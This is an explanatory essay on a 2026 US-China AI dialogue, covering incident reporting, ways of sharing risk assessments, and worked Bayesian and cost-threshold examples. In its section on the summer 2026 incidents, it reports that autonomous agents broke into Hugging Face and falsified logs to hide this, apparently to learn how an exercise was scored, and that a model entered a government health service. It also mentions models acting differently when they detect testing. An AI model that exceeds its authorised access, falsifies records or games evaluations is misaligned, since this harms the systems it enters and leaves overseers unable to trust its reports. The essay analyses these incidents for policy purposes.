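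The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call their dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had adopted Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry announced an "AI Dialogue", though NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reports that it also said it valued the American choice of words. The difference could matter if one delegation came to discuss systems far more capable than humans and the other AI in general.

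The governments planned the next exchange for November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings but warned against illusions about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert.

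Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. These public accounts describe shared principles rather than an exchange of assessments, though officials may have said more in private.

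### How a shared report handled disagreement

Experts from many countries have already tried to write a joint assessment. More than 100 of them contributed to the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition appeared in February 2026 with the support of about 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the European Union. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, according to TIME magazine.

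The contributors described how expert opinion on loss of control varied, what evidence was available, and where it was thin. They did not vote on a probability or average their estimates. They could agree, for example, that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for the worst scenarios, without agreeing on how likely later systems were to acquire them.

Reporting only that experts disagree avoids inventing a consensus, but readers can't tell whether the estimates range from 1% to 5% or from 1% to 50%. A list of individual estimates, with the main reason for each, would be more informative. Governments might find it harder to endorse, since newspapers would probably report the most extreme number.

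### The incidents of summer 2026

Trump and Xi had recent events to discuss when they met in September. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the exercise was scored.

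OpenAI later disclosed that in June, during another internal exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

Analysts could disagree about these incidents as governments A and B did about a contained one. The agents exceeded what their operators had authorised, though they did so in exercises and apparently caused limited damage. But OpenAI did not establish that its agents were behind the July attack until about a week after it ended, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The Hugging Face case is therefore weaker evidence that safeguards work than it would have been if OpenAI had stopped the agents itself.

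American experts mostly discussed what the incidents implied for the new channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant specialising in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to send an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been worth reporting by Triolo's standard but might not have been by Chan's.

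In China, official statements called for human control in general terms, while many commentators focused on American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. A reader who believed this would discount American warnings, but would find it harder to dismiss an incident that an American company had to admit.

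The two countries also have less equal access to the evidence than it appears. The US government can ask OpenAI for records, while China has to rely mainly on what the company and outside investigators publish. American officials have the same problem with Chinese laboratories. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese laboratory has had a similar incident, and that the public would learn of only one in ten such incidents. Hearing of no incident should lower her estimate only to about 47%.

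Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Until they do, a lack of reported incidents from either country will be weak evidence of safety.

### Four things to exchange

A government could give another its headline estimate, the evidence behind it, or its forecasts of what it would think after particular events. The two could also run a test together. Each form of exchange would help with a different problem:

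| Form of exchange | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves | What it reveals about capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline estimates | Neither side knows what the other claims to think | Neither can check the figure or see what it rests on | Little, unless a figure suddenly moves |
| Underlying evidence | The two sides know different things | They may interpret it differently, and each chooses what to show | Often a great deal |
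| Conditional forecasts | Neither side knows what would change the other's mind | Either can refuse to update when the time comes | Possibly how close a system is to some ability |
| Joint tests | The two sides dispute what happened | They may have different priors, and the test may not resemble real use | How the tested system performs |

A headline estimate of the risk is the easiest assessment to share, but the other government can't verify it, and misstating it carries no direct penalty. It may still reveal information to a government that trusts it. If government A raised its estimate from 5% to 20% in a year, its odds would have risen from 1/19 to 1/4. Government B could infer that A had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.75, and might suspect that one of A's laboratories had built something new.

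A can avoid the problem of trust by showing B evidence that B can check, but real evidence can still mislead when A selects it. Suppose both governments think a safety test fails 30% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. A shows B the records of three failures. If these are the only tests A has run, each failure has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the three together have a ratio of 27, which would raise B's estimate of the danger from 0.1% to 2.6%.

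Now suppose A has run 20 independent tests and left out the 17 passes. Each pass has a ratio of 70/90, or about 0.78, so the full set has a ratio of:

3³ × (70/90)¹⁷ ≈ 0.38

The complete record should therefore lower B's estimate to about 0.04%, even though A forged nothing. A could prevent this suspicion by giving B a list of planned tests before running them.

Evidence is also the most dangerous thing to share, because a detailed account of how agents broke into a network could help someone else break in, and a rival would learn from a full set of test records which methods produced a more capable system. EconoTimes reports that Chan suggested cooperation might begin with small exchanges of technical information, without exposing sensitive details.

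Conditional forecasts require the parties to name the events that would change their minds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, two governments could both say a military accident would make them "very worried" while imagining quite different accidents.

A joint test comes closest to the measurements that narrowed the dispute about Soviet explosions. If both sides choose the system, run the test and record the results together, neither has to trust the other's account. They could protect their secrets by testing a model that anyone can download, but this would show less about the secret systems that worry them most. The results may also be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem the International AI Safety Report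 discusses.

### A conditional forecast for A and B

Suppose A and B agree to test an openly available AI agent in a sealed copy of a hospital's computer network. They will run it 100 times and count the result as a failure if the agent leaves the permitted part of the network in five or more runs. Before the test, they agree on these probabilities:

| | If a catastrophe is coming this century | If no catastrophe is coming |
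|---|---|---|
| Agent fails | 80% | 10% |
| Agent passes | 20% | 90% |

A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and a pass has a ratio of 2/9. Each government can publish in advance what it will think after either result:

| | Now | If the agent fails | If the agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate | 20% | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| B's estimate | 0.1% | 0.79% | 0.02% |

If the agent fails, B's estimate of the chance of catastrophe will rise almost eightfold but stay below 1%. The two governments' odds will still differ by a factor of 250. The test can only ensure that both respond to the result as they said they would. B could still dismiss a failure by calling the test unrealistic, but A could then point to the forecast B had published.

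These ratios are invented, and a single test would probably justify a smaller one. The result would depend heavily on how often the agent would fail if no catastrophe were coming. If B put this rate at 30% instead of 10%, a failure would raise its estimate only to 0.27%. The two governments could learn something about the rate by running the same test on older systems that many people have used without serious harm. This would resemble measuring the rock beneath Nevada, but the comparison is imperfect because decades of safe use of one system would not show what later systems will do.

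The forecasts also give away something A did not state. Because A's possible future estimates must average out to its present one, B can calculate how likely A thinks a failure is:

(20 − 5.3) ÷ (66.7 − 5.3) ≈ 24%

This is harmless for a model that anyone can download. But if the event were one of A's secret systems gaining some dangerous ability by next summer, B could use the same calculation to work out how close A thought the system was. A could prevent this by withholding one of the three figures.

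### What an exchange might prevent

The best reason to exchange assessments may be to prevent a government from mistaking a technical event for an attack, rather than to compare forecasts for the rest of the century. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such a mistake could happen without shared criteria for reporting incidents and a common understanding of how to respond, EconoTimes reports.

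Suppose B finds AI agents from one of A's laboratories in its hospital computers and thinks there is a 30% chance that A sent them on purpose. B then learns that A sent a warning before B noticed anything. If A would send a warning 80% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time during a deliberate attack, B should lower its estimate to about 5%. That could prevent retaliation, even if A's and B's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe this century still differed by a factor of 250.

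A has to warn B before B complains. If B complained first and A then called the intrusion an accident, B would learn little, because A would probably say so whether or not it was true. The two governments would therefore do better to set up the channel and decide what to report before they need it.

Regular talks could also expose simpler confusions, such as different definitions of loss of control. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

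### Manipulation, secrecy and unchanged policy

If B always took an early warning as a sign of an accident, A could send one to disguise an attack. B could then trust the warning no more than any other unverified claim, and would want to see the laboratory's records.

A government could also use frightening evidence to slow a rival down. The Chinese commentators who attributed American interest in AI talks to fear of losing did not need to decide whether the danger was real. American officials could be just as suspicious of a Chinese proposal to limit the most advanced systems, since the United States is, in McGuire's judgment, ahead.

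Even sincere partners may be unable to protect the information they receive. Triolo thought an incident channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides guarded sensitive information. American officials already have reason for caution because they believe Beijing passed their warnings about Ukraine to Moscow. A laboratory might also report fewer incidents to its own government if it feared the details would reach a foreign competitor.

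The most serious doubt is whether agreement would change what either government does. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. McGuire suggested that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

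Greater alarm could even make cooperation harder. Suppose evidence convinces A that any developer of the most powerful AI systems may lose control of them, but that a careful developer is much more likely to keep control. A might slow down, or it might hurry to build them before B does, especially if it thinks B's laboratories are careless. B could use the same evidence to justify speeding up too.

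### Acting together with different estimates

Governments do not need equal estimates to support the same measure. Each needs only to think the danger is large enough to justify the cost. For a measure that reduces the risk of a catastrophe, the threshold is:

threshold = cost of the measure ÷ (loss from a catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Suppose both governments put the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. An incident channel might cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. It would be worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe were above $1 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.01%. Strict testing of new systems before release might cost $250 billion and halve the risk, which gives a threshold of 0.5%. A halt to the largest training runs might also halve the risk but cost $5 trillion, so its threshold would be 10%.

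A and B would then support these measures before and after the hospital test:

| Measure | Threshold | Before the test | If the agent fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 0.01% | Both | Both | Both |
| Testing before release | 0.5% | A only | Both | A only |
| Halt to the largest training runs | 10% | A only | A only | Neither |

If the agent fails, A and B will agree on strict testing even though A puts the risk at 67% and B at less than 1%. Trying to agree on a probability first could waste years, since no plausible result would bring their estimates together. Similarly, both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament ranked AI as the top priority for a small extra budget, despite their different estimates.

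The example leaves out how one government's choice affects the value of the other's. If B tested its own systems and A did not, the measure might remove only a tenth of the risk, and B's threshold for joining would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. B, with its risk estimate of 0.79%, would then refuse, even though it would accept if it were sure that A would comply. With these figures, B should join only if it thinks A is at least 54% likely to comply.

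So B has to learn something about A, but A's exact probability may not be the most useful thing to learn. It might be enough for A to say that its probability is above the threshold, accept the same inspections and show that it has already made some of the sacrifices. A would reveal less this way than by publishing an estimate. The commitment problem would remain, because A might still withdraw later if a sudden lead became valuable enough.

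The two governments may also have different thresholds. The one that leads in AI gives up more when both slow down, and the one that trusts its own laboratories may expect less benefit from testing. A negotiator who wanted B's support could therefore try to reduce the cost of the measure instead of raising B's estimate. If testing cost $40 billion instead of $250 billion and still halved the risk, B's threshold would be 0.08%, and B would accept testing at its original estimate of 0.1%.

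Scientists from China and the West have agreed on limits for AI without having to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, called for red lines that no AI system should cross. One red line was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A scientist could support that rule whether they thought such a system had a 1% or a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

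Trump and Xi seem to have reached an understanding of this kind in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA reports that the written statements from the meeting left it out. The two governments might disagree about whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds has complied with the understanding.
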